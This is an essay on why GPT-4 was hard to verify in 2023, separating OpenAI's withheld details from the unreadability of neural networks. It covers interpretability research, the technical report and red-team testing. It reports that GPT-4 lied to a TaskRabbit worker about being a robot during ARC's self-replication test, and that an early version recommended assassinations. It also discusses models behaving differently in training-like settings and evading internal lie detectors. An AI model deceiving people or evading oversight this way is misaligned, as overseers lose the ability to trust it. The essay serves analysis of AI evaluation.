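# Withheld details and unreadable networks in the 2023 arguments about verifying GPT-4

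## Two reasons a model can be hard to check

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text, which the American company OpenAI released in March 2023. Critics said that nobody outside OpenAI could verify it, for two reasons. First, OpenAI had withheld many details, including the model's size and training data, from its technical report. Second, nobody, including OpenAI's engineers, could read what the model computed. People often treated these complaints as one, which made it seem that OpenAI could resolve both by publishing more.

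But a company can't publish an explanation that nobody has. How much disclosure could have helped outsiders in 2023 therefore depends on what they wanted to check, and on whether OpenAI was withholding the information they needed or nobody had it.

### What there is to disclose

A language model is a neural network, a very long chain of simple arithmetic. Its basic unit, loosely called a neuron, takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the total, usually after replacing a negative total with zero. For example, a neuron with the weights 2 and −1 passes on 1 when it receives 3 and 5. When it receives 3 and 8, the total is −2, so it passes on 0. The weights stay the same for every input, while the numbers the neuron passes on, called its activations, depend on the input. Anyone who has all the weights and knows how the neurons connect can calculate every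 activation for any input.

The architecture specifies how many neurons there are, how many layers they form, and how they connect. Most current language models use an architecture called the transformer, which alternates two kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information from one position in the text to another. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers consist of ordinary neurons and work on each position separately. Engineers choose the architecture, so they can describe it, often in a page or two.

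A network's weights start out random, and training sets them without anyone choosing their values. The network processes examples from the training data, and a program measures how wrong the outputs were (the "loss"), then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the loss smaller. For a language model, the examples are passages of text, and the task is to predict the next word or fragment of a word. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, and it is the main reason outsiders can't simply repeat the training. Leading developers run tens of thousands of chips, or more, for weeks or months.

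This stage produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers then train it further to turn it into a chat model, which follows instructions and refuses some requests. One of the main methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare the model's answers, and a training program adjusts the weights to make the kinds of answers they preferred more likely. These adjustments go into the same weights as everything else, so an inspector can't open a separate file of rules to find out what the model will refuse.

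### Secrecy, illiteracy and opacity

Seven years before GPT-4, Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguished three ways an algorithm can be opaque to the people it affects, using spam filters, credit scoring, fraud detection and search engines as examples. The first is "intentional corporate or state secrecy". The second is technical illiteracy, where the public lacks the training to follow what an expert could. The third comes from machine learning itself and the scale at which it becomes useful. Burrell drew these distinctions because which remedy could prevent harm depends on which form of opacity is present.

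Burrell calls all three "opacity". It is less confusing to call the deliberate kind "secrecy" and use "opacity" only for the kind that comes from machine learning.

A developer can end secrecy by choosing to. OpenAI knows how many weights GPT-4 has and what text it collected for training, and it could publish both tomorrow without any new research, though it may have good or bad reasons not to. Technical illiteracy takes longer to fix, but a regulator without engineers can hire some. Deciding to disclose more doesn't remove opacity. The developer holds every weight and can record every activation, but it has no document, even a secret one, that explains what the weights do together.

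The difficulty in understanding a network is closer to having too many measurements than too few. In *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, Mounk asked Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who studies the insides of networks, about the comparison with brains. Bau replied that neuroscientists can spend five years on a handful of neurons, while a computer scientist can look at billions of signals within minutes. He called this "an embarrassment of data". The hard part is working out what information those signals carry, and then which of it the network uses.

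In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) build on Burrell to distinguish systems that are opaque in practice from systems that are opaque in principle. A system is opaque in practice when a competent person could understand any piece of it but there are too many pieces to understand them all, or when the developer replaces it before anyone can finish a review. It is opaque in principle when no human, whether user or developer, can understand it. They put neural networks in both groups, though they allow that some small models may be transparent.

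"In principle" looks too strong. One reason they give is that the relevant mathematics may not be known yet, but it might be discovered later. Another is that training determines part of what the program does, with nobody overseeing each step. That is true, but it shows only that nobody understood the result when training stopped. Somebody might work it out afterwards, as with the network for clock arithmetic described below.

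### Three things "verify" can mean

The word "verify" did a good deal of damage in these arguments, because it covers at least three questions that call for different evidence.

Outsiders may want to check a developer's factual claims, such as that its model has a certain number of weights, that it got a certain score on a bar exam, or that the exam questions were not in the training data. To check an exam score, they need the questions, the exact prompts, the marking scheme and access to the same version of the model. To check that the questions were not in the training data, they need the training data. To check a figure for training compute, they need logs or bills, or the means to repeat the run. Secrecy hinders checks of factual claims more than other kinds of checks, and disclosure helps them most. But outsiders can't verify a published number until they have something to compare it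 with.

A behavioural test checks a model only by its outputs on chosen inputs. To run one, an outsider needs permission to use the model, some assurance that the developer isn't changing it between tests, and a way to tell good answers from bad. The outsider doesn't need the weights, training data or architecture. For example, anyone with paid access to a model whose details are secret can ask it a thousand legal questions and count the errors.

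Behavioural tests give only limited help in checking whether a model is aligned, meaning that it pursues what its developers or users intend, including in situations that no test has covered. If testers draw 10,000 prompts at random from ordinary use and find no failure, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate on such prompts is below about 0.03%. At that rate, a service that handles 100 million prompts a day could still have 30,000 failures a day. The estimate also applies only to prompts like those in the sample, so it doesn't cover prompts designed by an attacker or situations that first come up next year.

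There are two ways to check a model more thoroughly than by testing a sample of inputs. One is to try every input, which is infeasible for language because a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows around 10^470 prompts of just 100 fragments. The other is to understand the model's mechanism well enough to infer how it behaves on every input. This kind of research, which explains a network's behaviour from its weights and activations, is called interpretability.

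Bau answered Mounk with an example of why it isn't enough to ask a model about its decisions. A woman asks whether a model turned down her loan because of her sex, and the model replies that it doesn't know her sex. Developers train models to produce that sort of reply, so it is poor evidence either way. To find out, one would have to look inside the model for a representation of the applicant's sex, change it, and see whether the decision changes.

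### A network with nothing hidden

All this is easier to see in a network small enough to follow. In January 2023, two months before GPT-4 came out, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) described a transformer that did only addition modulo 113. This works like arithmetic on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, so 100 plus 20 is 120 minus 113, or 7.

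The network had one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons. Its dimensions give roughly 226,000 weights, compared with billions or trillions in general-purpose models. The researchers trained it on about 3,800 (30%) of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and kept the rest for testing. They published the code and saved copies of the network. Nothing was withheld from the lead researcher, Neel Nanda, who had the architecture, the data, the weights and every activation. He had not predicted the method the network would learn, or steered it toward that method. When training finished, the network gave the right answers, but he did not know how. Quanta Magazine (2024) reports that it took him "some effort" to find out.

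The method turned out to be trigonometry. The network places each number on a circle, so that adding two numbers becomes adding two angles. It uses several circles, each with its own frequency k, and places the number a at k × a/113 of a full turn. When k = 14, the number 100 sits at 1400/113 turns, which is twelve whole turns and 44/113 of another. The number 20 sits at 54/113 of a turn after dropping whole turns. Adding the two angles gives 98/113 of a turn, which is also the position of the number 7, since 14 × 7 = 98.

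A network has no protractor, so it works with sines and cosines. Write w for 2πk/113. The first layer of weights converts a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The attention and MLP layers combine these by the schoolbook identity

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and its partner for the sine. The last weights then score every candidate answer c by computing cos(w(a+b−c)). This equals 1, the highest value a cosine can take, exactly when a + b − c is a multiple of 113.

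One circle would be enough in theory, but the margin between right and wrong answers would be tiny. With k = 14 alone, the right answer to 100 + 20, which is 7, scores 1 and the wrong answer 15 scores 0.998. The network Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the scores, so the waves reinforce each other at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere. If the five count equally, 7 scores 5, while 15 scores only about 1.4 and 8 about −2.

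An appealing explanation of a network can easily be wrong, so Nanda and colleagues tested theirs in several ways. They looked for the circles in the weights and found that the first layer had sizeable components at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, five of which mattered later on. They approximated the map from the neurons to the final scores using only sines and cosines of those five frequencies, which left out less than 0.55% of the whole. They also checked each neuron, and for 433 of the 512, a simple formula in a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in activity.

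Interventions gave more convincing evidence that the explanation described how the network worked. When the researchers replaced those 433 neurons with their formulas, the loss rose by 3% and accuracy did not change. When they deleted any one of the five frequencies from the final scores, the loss jumped. When they deleted everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%, so the parts that the explanation left out had been slightly worsening the network's performance.

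The same network shows that a model can perform well on tested inputs and badly on untested ones. Early in training, it got all 3,800 of its training pairs right because it had memorised the answers, but it did badly on the other 8,900. A test that used only training pairs would have found it perfectly accurate. It became accurate on the rest only after around 10,000 passes through the data, a sudden late improvement that researchers call grokking.

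Inside the network, the change was gradual. Nanda and colleagues went back through the saved copies and measured how much of the final method was already present. Between roughly the 1,400th and the 9,400th pass, the trigonometric machinery steadily took shape while the loss on both the training pairs and the test pairs stayed flat. The ordinary behavioural scores therefore didn't show that the network was replacing one way of working with another. The researchers could see this only because they had already deciphered the finished network and knew what to look for.

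Publishing the weights did not make this network readable. Anyone who downloads them gets a couple of hundred thousand decimal numbers, with no labels to explain what they do. Working out the mechanism took "significant amounts of manual effort", according to the paper, even though the right answers to the problem were known beforehand. Addition modulo 113 has a defined correct output for every input, but nobody has written down what a chat model's users and developers intend in every case. Even with a complete account of the chat model's mechanism, people could still disagree about whether it does what it should.

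The effort still succeeded, which is evidence against the view that trained networks are unreadable by nature, but researchers disagree about how completely it succeeded. Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had "fully" reverse engineered the algorithm. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, who include one of the original researchers, disagreed about the MLP layer. The earlier work had described the layer's inputs and outputs but had not explained how the neurons computed the outputs from the inputs, and the only way to confirm that they did was to run every possible input.

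Running every input is feasible for 12,769 pairs but not for language. Yip and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard, under which an explanation counts as understanding to the extent that it lets someone guarantee the layer's behaviour from the weights with less work than trying all the inputs. They met this standard for a close relative of Nanda's network, with fixed attention and a clock of 59 hours. That network uses a somewhat different method, the "pizza" algorithm. It averages the two points on the circle, and the neurons then double the resulting angle. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron acts like one thin rectangle under a curve, and that together the rectangles approximate the area, which is an integral with a known value. This let them calculate an upper limit on the layer's error across all inputs without running them. The bar was low, since any guaranteed relative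 error under 100% counted as a success, but the guarantee covers inputs no one has tried.

Two networks can thus do the same sums by different methods, and you can't tell which method a network uses from its correct answers alone. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, judged that earlier work had still not fully explained how the separate frequencies combine into a solution. In their account, each neuron gives a noisy signal, and combining the signals is in effect a majority vote that cancels the noise. They also showed how the random starting weights determine each neuron's final frequency. Their network is simpler than Nanda's, with no attention layer, and their main experiments use a clock of 23 hours. Much of their theory covers neurons that square their input, while their experiments mostly use the ordinary kind that replaces negative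 numbers with zero.

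## GPT-4's technical report of March 2023: what OpenAI withheld and why

OpenAI published much less about GPT-4 than the researchers had about their clock-arithmetic network. It released the model on 14 March 2023 with the 98-page *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Most of the criticism that followed stemmed from one sentence in the report, in which the company said it would give "no further details" about the architecture (including the model's size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, given "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

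### What the report contained

OpenAI had already given a few details by that point and gave a few more later in the document, but a competent engineer could have guessed most of them. GPT-4 is a transformer. OpenAI trained it to predict the next fragment of text, using public data such as web pages and data licensed from other companies, and then tuned it with human feedback. The later details are that training finished in August 2022, that most of the pretraining data dates from before September 2021, and that OpenAI filtered out some erotic text before training.

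The report gives far more detail about results. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, around the 90th percentile of human candidates, while its predecessor GPT-3.5 scored 213, around the 10th. The second half of the report is a "system card", which describes the model's risks and what OpenAI did about them. It compares an early version of GPT-4, tuned only to follow instructions, with the version OpenAI released.

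The system card is also more specific about training than the list of withheld details suggests. To train refusals, for example, OpenAI gave a copy of GPT-4 a prompt, an answer and a written rubric, and had it sort the answer into categories such as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal or an answer with forbidden content. The training program then rewarded refusals when the prompt asked for something harmful, and rewarded answers when the prompt was known to be harmless. OpenAI didn't publish how many such prompts it used or how much weight these rewards carried, so nobody could have repeated the procedure exactly, though a rival could have learned something from the description.

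OpenAI also withheld GPT-4's weights, though its list of withheld details didn't mention them. If it had published everything on the list, outsiders would have had a good description of GPT-4 but no copy to examine.

### Predicting the loss

One technical result did get a section of its own. A training run as large as GPT-4's costs too much to repeat with different settings, so OpenAI wanted to know in advance how it would turn out. It trained a series of smaller models with the same methods, none using more than 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, and fitted an equation to their final losses:

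L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the training compute and L is the loss at the end of training. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows, and c is the loss that would remain however much compute OpenAI used.

In an invented example, compute is measured as a fraction of GPT-4's, and the fit to the small models gives a = 0.4, b = −0.1 and c = 0.9. A model with 1/10,000 of the compute then has a loss of 0.4 × 2.51 + 0.9, or about 1.90. With 1/100 of the compute the loss is 1.53, and for GPT-4 itself, where C = 1, it is 1.30. OpenAI made its real prediction shortly after the run began, without looking at any partial results. It measured the loss on its own internal code, which was not in the training data, and reports that the prediction was highly accurate.

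OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from HumanEval, a public test, using models trained with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

Predicting the loss was impressive engineering. It shows that OpenAI's training methods behave consistently over a ten-thousandfold increase in compute, which is useful to know before paying for a large training run. It is no evidence about how GPT-4 works, because the loss is a single average over a large amount of text. A life insurer can predict quite accurately how many of its customers will die next year without knowing what any of them will die of. In the clock-arithmetic network, the loss stayed flat for thousands of training passes while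 the network replaced one method of computation with another.

Forecasting average performance accurately does not make it much easier to predict particular abilities. OpenAI itself gave the example of a task called Hindsight Neglect, which involves judging whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had got worse at this task as they got larger, and GPT-4 reversed the trend.

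Outsiders couldn't check the forecast of GPT-4's final loss without the small models, the internal code and the compute figures. OpenAI published a chart, but its horizontal axis set GPT-4's compute to 1, so it shows the other models' compute only relative to GPT-4's. OpenAI also didn't publish the values of a, b and c, the constants in the fitted scaling law. It could have ended this secrecy by releasing a spreadsheet and a few files, and its claim about the loss would then have been well confirmed.

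### Competition and safety

OpenAI had given two reasons for withholding the details, competition and safety, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, said in interviews that week that competition mattered more. He told Vincent of The Verge, in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a long time to build, he said, and many other companies wanted to do the same. He expected safety to matter more as models became capable of greater harm. He gave the same ranking to Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe'*.

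Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, thought OpenAI had little to protect. In a tweet included in Vice's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy*, he wrote that OpenAI wasn't doing anything that others with the resources couldn't do. But William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI and one of the report's sharpest critics, told VentureBeat that companies such as Anthropic had reproduced many of OpenAI's earlier results because they knew the methods, and that others were taking less time to copy each new product. If he was right, OpenAI had a real commercial reason to withhold details.

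The safety reason is harder to assess, because it depends on who would have used the information. Knowing how many weights GPT-4 has doesn't help anyone build a bomb, and a person who wanted dangerous advice could try asking the model without knowing its size. The withheld details would mostly have helped other wealthy developers build a similar model sooner, perhaps with weaker safeguards. So in 2023 both the safety reason and the competitive reason were largely about slowing down competitors.

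The system card gives some support to this reading. In it, OpenAI worried that releasing GPT-4 could speed up a race between developers and lower safety standards. Skilled forecasters it consulted on reducing that risk suggested, among other things, waiting another six months and publicising the model more quietly. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before the launch, partly for this reason, but didn't wait the additional six. A paragraph on model size seems unlikely to have spurred rivals more than the product did.

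Sutskever also rejected OpenAI's original commitment to openness. The company had said at its founding in 2015 that it would "freely collaborate" with others, and when Vincent asked why it had changed its approach, he answered, "Flat out, we were wrong." He predicted that within a few years everybody would see that open-sourcing AI was unwise. That prediction did not hold even at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, said less than two years later that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'* (2025).

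Some critics suspected a third reason, fear of copyright lawsuits. Ben Schmidt, a former history professor who was then a vice president at the data company Nomic, pointed to the artists who were suing Stability AI over its image generator. Stability had used a public dataset, so artists could look up whether their pictures were in it, but writers had no such way to check GPT-4's training data. When Vincent raised the legal question, Sutskever replied that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the number of parameters (weights). He didn't answer when asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material. This doesn't show that fear of lawsuits was the motive, but disclosure could have settled whether particular books were in the training data.

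### What the critics wanted to check

Schmidt's main complaint was about bias. In *Calling it shut on OpenAI* (Schmidt 2023), a Twitter thread that spread widely on the day of the release, he argued that people need to know a model's biases before they can decide where not to use it, and that OpenAI had made this "impossible" by hiding the training data. He had reasons to distrust the company's choices. For GPT-2, OpenAI had selected "high quality" web pages by how many upvotes their links received on Reddit. Schmidt's company had mapped a public recreation of that collection, and he reported that awful material was easy to find in it. For GPT-3, OpenAI had at least published a breakdown of its training data, though Gizmodo's *GPT-4 Is a Giant Black Box* notes that 16% came from two sources labelled only "Books1" and "Books2".

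Other companies had already disclosed the kind of information Schmidt was asking for. He told Gizmodo that the papers on Google's Gopher and Meta's LLaMA, two other language models, gave the training data's size, origin and processing steps, although neither company released the full dataset.

OpenAI responded that the training data was a form of technology and that it had tested GPT-4 for bias directly. It acknowledged that the model had "various biases" that would take time to characterise, and that both the early and released versions continued to reinforce stereotypes.

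Anyone with access to GPT-4 could give it pairs of prompts that differed only in a person's name or sex and count the differences in the answers, so "impossible" was too strong. The training data wouldn't have replaced such a test, because OpenAI's later tuning had changed the model's behaviour a good deal. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-4 answered about 30% correctly before that tuning and about 60% after it, a difference nobody could have worked out from the pretraining data.

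The training data would have given testers a better idea of where to look. Schmidt told Vincent that he wouldn't trust a self-driving car that had never trained in snow. Testers who knew that snow was missing from the training data would know to test the car in it. Without the data, they have to think of snow themselves, along with many other conditions. This is a good argument for disclosure, though a narrower one than Schmidt made.

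Falcon cared about whether the report counted as science. He told VentureBeat that researchers who publish a benchmark score normally also publish the code and describe the data so that others can confirm the score. OpenAI's report looked like an academic paper but left both out. He compared it to a fried-chicken recipe with a secret ingredient. Google's papers, he said, were at least recipes that somebody could follow, even if only four people in the world had the skill. Falcon accepted that a company may keep its methods to itself, but he objected to its "masquerading as research".

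OpenAI had done a fair amount to help others reproduce GPT-4's scores, as distinct from the model itself. It took the exams from public sources, described its prompts and marking in an appendix, and released Evals, its software for running such tests. With paid access to the model, an outsider could give GPT-4 many of the same exams and compare the results. Outsiders could also try to repeat one safety result, that GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time on a public set of sentence openings, against 6.48% for GPT-3.5. But they would have needed OpenAI's own prompts to check its reported figure that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content. Without the training data, nobody could tell how far the exam scores reflected memorised questions, which became a separate dispute.

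Falcon was right that the model couldn't be reproduced, since that would have required the architecture, the data and the training method, which OpenAI withheld. But publishing them would have helped only the few organisations that could afford the training run, and those were the competitors OpenAI had in mind. An unconfirmed leak in July 2023 gave figures for some of these details, but it didn't give anyone a copy of GPT-4.

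Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, also told Vice that she found it hard to rely on results she couldn't verify or replicate. She complained that OpenAI hadn't disclosed the hours human raters had worked or the emissions from training. These are the clearest cases of secrecy in the argument, because OpenAI presumably had the payroll records and electricity bills, and no behavioural test can reveal how much electricity a training run used. Neither of OpenAI's reasons for withholding details fits the raters' hours very well. It had more reason to withhold the energy figure, since a rival could use it to estimate the training compute.

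Some critics objected on safety grounds. Falcon asked how ethical researchers were supposed to suggest solutions "if this model goes wrong". Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, accused OpenAI of ignoring "the most basic risk mitigation strategies". Sutskever partly agreed, telling Vincent that there was "merit" in the idea that openness helps people develop safeguards, and that it would be good if more people studied the models. OpenAI's alternative was to give certain academic and research institutions access to its systems.

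Whether that was enough depends on what the researchers wanted to do. Finding failures requires only the ability to run the model. Testing a repair requires changing the model, by retraining or otherwise, so researchers need the weights or a service that lets outsiders adjust them. Knowing the model size, hardware and training compute, which much of the argument was about, would have helped little with either task.

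Jess Whittlestone, then head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Vincent that OpenAI had good reasons for withholding details. But she said that individual companies shouldn't be making such decisions, and that independent third parties should have a larger role. The EU has since made some disclosures a legal requirement.

### What the outside testers had

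OpenAI's best reply to the safety critics was that outsiders had already examined GPT-4. Starting in August 2022, it recruited more than 50 experts for "red teaming", which means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023) called the resulting system card "unusually explicit". One tester, the chemical engineer Andrew White, told Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023) that he had used GPT-4 with added tools to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. Findings like this helped OpenAI train the model to refuse such requests.

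The test that drew most attention came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an American nonprofit. ARC tested whether GPT-4 could survive on its own by earning money, copying itself to new servers and avoiding shutdown. It connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and hand tasks to copies of itself. ARC then set the model tasks such as carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person or installing a language model on a new server. In one case the model messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The model, which had been instructed to reason in writing, wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

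ARC concluded that the versions of GPT-4 it tested were ineffective at replicating on their own. According to OpenAI's system card, ARC had early access to several versions but could not fine-tune them, meaning train them further on tasks of its own choosing. It also didn't have the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at some kinds of problem. OpenAI stated that a reliable judgement about the released model would require ARC to test that version and do its own fine-tuning.

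Fine-tuning matters because a model may have abilities that prompts fail to bring out. Even if ARC couldn't get GPT-4 to copy itself with prompts, someone who trained it to do so might succeed. ARC's negative result is therefore weaker than it sounds, and it comes from testing an earlier version of GPT-4.

Nathan Labenz tested GPT-4 full-time for two months as a red teamer. He described his access in *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*, a podcast from shortly after the launch. He had a text-only version, under a code name, that could handle about 8,000 word fragments at a time. "They did not tell us any of the methods," he said, but he soon found that this early version would do anything he asked. When he said he wanted to slow down AI progress and rejected its milder ideas, it recommended targeted assassination, and it named people when he asked who.

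Labenz also built a set-up much like ARC's, in which GPT-4 could run code and delegate to itself, and asked whether Queen Elizabeth, who had recently died, was still alive. The program found the right web pages, searched a headline for one exact phrase, didn't find it and concluded that she was alive. Another copy of the model checked and approved the answer. Labenz judged that even the raw version was probably safe to release, because it wasn't capable enough to get out of control.

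Limited access held these testers back more than withheld information did. Knowing how OpenAI had trained the model would have helped Labenz guess which faults were likely to survive into the final version, but he found serious ones in a few weeks without that knowledge. ARC needed permission to fine-tune and a copy of the final version, and it could have used both without knowing the number of weights. OpenAI could have allowed the fine-tuning. ARC lacked the final version partly because of timing, since OpenAI was still changing the model and ran its own adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March, four days before the release. OpenAI later acknowledged in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, an account of its methods, that the version testers receive can affect what they find.

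Other limits would have remained even with full access. The testers were mostly people with ties to English-speaking Western countries, as OpenAI acknowledged, and they could try only a tiny share of possible prompts. Aviv Ovadya, one of the testers, wrote that "red teaming alone is not enough", in a passage that appears in Futurism's *How About a Break?*. He had just got the released ChatGPT to write scam emails on the first try. In the CAPTCHA episode, the model wrote down a reason for lying before it lied. Nothing on OpenAI's list would show whether that reason reflects the computation inside the network that produced the lie.

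In the paragraph after the list of withheld details, OpenAI also said that it was "committed to independent auditing" and planned to share further technical details with additional third parties. This promise was limited, because the third parties were to advise OpenAI on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of transparency, which meant helping it decide what to publish. OpenAI didn't name them, set a date or undertake to publish their advice, so readers of the report couldn't tell whether it kept its word.

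ARC's evaluation team, which later became a separate organisation called METR, did not regard itself as an auditor. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. METR has since done work closer to auditing, including a 2025 review of the methodology behind OpenAI's safety testing of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download.

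## The claim that nobody could read GPT-4, and how it merged with the complaint about secrecy

OpenAI had most of the information that critics of GPT-4's technical report asked for. Within about two weeks of the release, other people were making a different complaint, that OpenAI didn't understand the model either.

### "Not even their creators"

The best-known wording comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the risks of powerful technologies, wrote that AI companies were racing to build systems that nobody, "not even their creators", could understand, predict or reliably control. It asked them to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. By early May, more than 27,000 people had signed. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter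 Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter after consulting experts such as the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

The letter footnotes its claims about risk and about how capable the models had become, but not this one. In early April, Samuel Bowman's *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) supplied much of the missing support. Bowman worked at New York University and at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. He described his eight points as fairly common views among the researchers building these models, most of whom worked in private labs, so his survey is closer to an admission by insiders than to a complaint from outside.

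Bowman treated prediction, control and understanding separately. Developers could forecast a model's loss, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, but they couldn't predict which skills the model would have, so a company that paid for a larger model was "buying a mystery box". GPT-3 had been in wide public use for several months before anyone discovered that it did better on hard problems when asked to write out its reasoning.

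Control was not much better, because training made models useful but couldn't guarantee that they would behave well in every situation they might plausibly meet. Bowman thought this problem was getting worse in one respect, because more capable models are better at recognising the circumstances of their training. Such a model could learn to behave well in those circumstances and differently elsewhere. Passing a behavioural test that resembles training is therefore weak evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere, which is a good practical reason for wanting to look inside it.

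Bowman wrote that no technique in early 2023 could set out "in any satisfactory way" what knowledge, reasoning or goals a model was using when it produced an answer. Researchers had used coarse tools to find, for instance, that models represent colour words internally in a pattern that closely matches human colour perception, and that a model trained only on lists of moves in a board game keeps track of the board. But researchers had to think of each question first, and the tools couldn't produce a list of everything a model was using.

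Bowman was pessimistic about doing much better. Several methods that seemed to explain a model had later proved severely misleading, and a model's written reasoning didn't reliably match the process that produced its answer. He also argued that with hundreds of billions of connections in a network, any precise explanation was "doomed to be too complex for any human to understand".

That last argument goes too far. A litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, yet an engineer can learn most of what matters about it from its temperature and pressure. In the clock-arithmetic network, Nanda and colleagues replaced roughly 200,000 weights with a few lines of trigonometry. A language model probably has no summary that short, because a full explanation would have to include the huge number of separate facts the model has absorbed. But finding out whether a model is deceiving its user doesn't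 require a full explanation.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about AI for two decades, made the most sweeping version of the claim. In an article for TIME on 29 March, he wrote that humanity could in principle survive creating something much smarter than itself, but that this would take precision, preparation and new scientific insights, and probably AI that didn't consist of "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers". He also argued that nobody could tell whether a model was conscious, because "we have no idea how to decode anything" that goes on in those arrays.

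"Anything" was an exaggeration, given the tools Bowman described. Yudkowsky was more measured a few months later, in a roundtable whose transcript Scott Aaronson published as *Will AI Destroy Us?*. He agreed that researchers would keep decoding "one more little fact" at a time, but predicted that they would never understand a language model as well as people understood the inside of a chess program in 1997. That standard is useful because programmers wrote the rules those chess programs used to value a position, so they could look up why a program preferred one move to another, while nobody wrote equivalent rules in GPT-4.

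Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who was on leave at OpenAI, was more hopeful about the research. He described work at Berkeley in which researchers trained a model to state falsehoods, such as that two plus two is five. They could still find the truth represented in one of its internal layers, before the output layer overrode it. A similar method might one day serve as a lie detector. Yudkowsky expected such a detector to work on moderately intelligent models, but he doubted that companies would stop when it went off, and he thought a smart enough model might route its thoughts around it. Aaronson conceded that there was still no mathematical theory "that really deeply explains what they're doing".

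None of this was direct evidence about GPT-4. Bowman was describing the whole field, and Aaronson's main project at OpenAI was a method for marking text as machine-written. OpenAI's later attempts to read its own models are better evidence. The general picture still holds, however. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), existing methods give only partial explanations, and only of processes simpler than the high-level abilities people most want to understand.

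### Different complaints, different remedies

Yudkowsky did not complain about withheld details in his TIME article. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, a falling cap on the computing power anyone could use, a record of every AI chip sold, and governments willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He would have had no reason to change the article if OpenAI had published GPT-4's size and training data.

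The Future of Life Institute didn't ask OpenAI to publish the details either. It wanted audits by independent experts, a system for tracking powerful models and large pools of computing power, and research to make models "interpretable" and "transparent", which it listed separately. It even cited OpenAI's technical report, which Falcon had accused of masquerading as research, as evidence that AI was becoming competitive with humans.

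Documents could mostly have satisfied the critics of OpenAI's secrecy. Schmidt wanted the training data, Falcon wanted the code and methods, and Luccioni wanted to know the raters' hours and the emissions. OpenAI could have met all of these requests even if nobody could explain the network.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known sceptics about language models, made both complaints in Aaronson's roundtable, at different points and for different reasons. He was first talking about experiments. He suspected that OpenAI trained its models on the failures that he and other critics posted online, which would spoil those examples as tests. He added that "we don't actually know what's in GPT-4", that it might even contain a few simple hand-written rules, and that researchers could therefore no longer do the kind of science they used to do. OpenAI could have quickly resolved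 this uncertainty by disclosing the details.

Much later in the conversation, Marcus called language models "too much of a black box" to be the route to alignment, because nobody could put explicit constraints into them. He wanted researchers to spend less time on language models, and here he asked nothing of OpenAI. He advised any 18-year-old listener to study neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules.

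### How the complaints merged

The public heard the two complaints at almost the same time, and partly from the same people. On 20 March, six days after GPT-4's release, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research nonprofit in Washington, announced that it would file a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency. It filed the complaint on 30 March, the day after Yudkowsky's article. CAIDP's head, Marc Rotenberg, and Marcus had both signed the pause letter.

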